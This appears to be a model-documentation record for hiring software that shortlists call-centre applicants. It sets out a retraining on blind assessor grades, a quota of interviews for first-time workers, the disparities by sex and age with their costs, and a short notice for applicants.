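| Aim | Find applicants who will handle customers' calls well. The software chooses 100 of 1,000 for interview; people make the job offers. |
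| Target | A "good" grade from trained assessors who read call transcripts without names. The previous target was a "good" rating from a supervisor. |
| Known disparities | The old version invited 42 women and 58 men, and the new one invites 48 and 52. Of 200 applicants aged 40 or over, the old version invited 22 and the new one invites 17. We have not resolved this. |
| Change 1 (repair) | We retrained the model on the assessors' grades. |
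| Reason for change 1 | Supervisors rated 45% of a sample of 200 women good, and assessors 57%. For men, both figures were 60%. |
| Cost of change 1 | 200 hours of assessors' time. The model now learns from 400 employees instead of 2,000, so its scores are less precise. |
| Change 2 (policy) | Ten of the 100 interviews go to the best-scoring applicants without work experience who would otherwise miss the cut-off. Their scores stay the same. |
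| Reason for change 2 | The managers want to offer more people a first job. |
| Cost of change 2 | The ten have an average score of 0.52, and the ten they displace 0.62. We expect one fewer good employee among the 100 people interviewed (10 × 0.10). |
| Approver | The head of recruitment, on 7 December 2026, after advice from the review board. The board's lawyer objected to the effect on older applicants. |
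| Review date | 7 June 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model. |

The separate entries let a reader accept the repair and reject the policy. The firm would most like to leave out the figure for older applicants, since the ten places for first-time workers may have caused the fall. An auditor can test whether they did by running the new model without those places.

Applicants need a much shorter notice on the page where they apply: "Software helps us choose whom to interview. It predicts how well you would handle customers' calls. We keep 10 of every 100 interviews for people who have never had a job." The notice should link to the full record.
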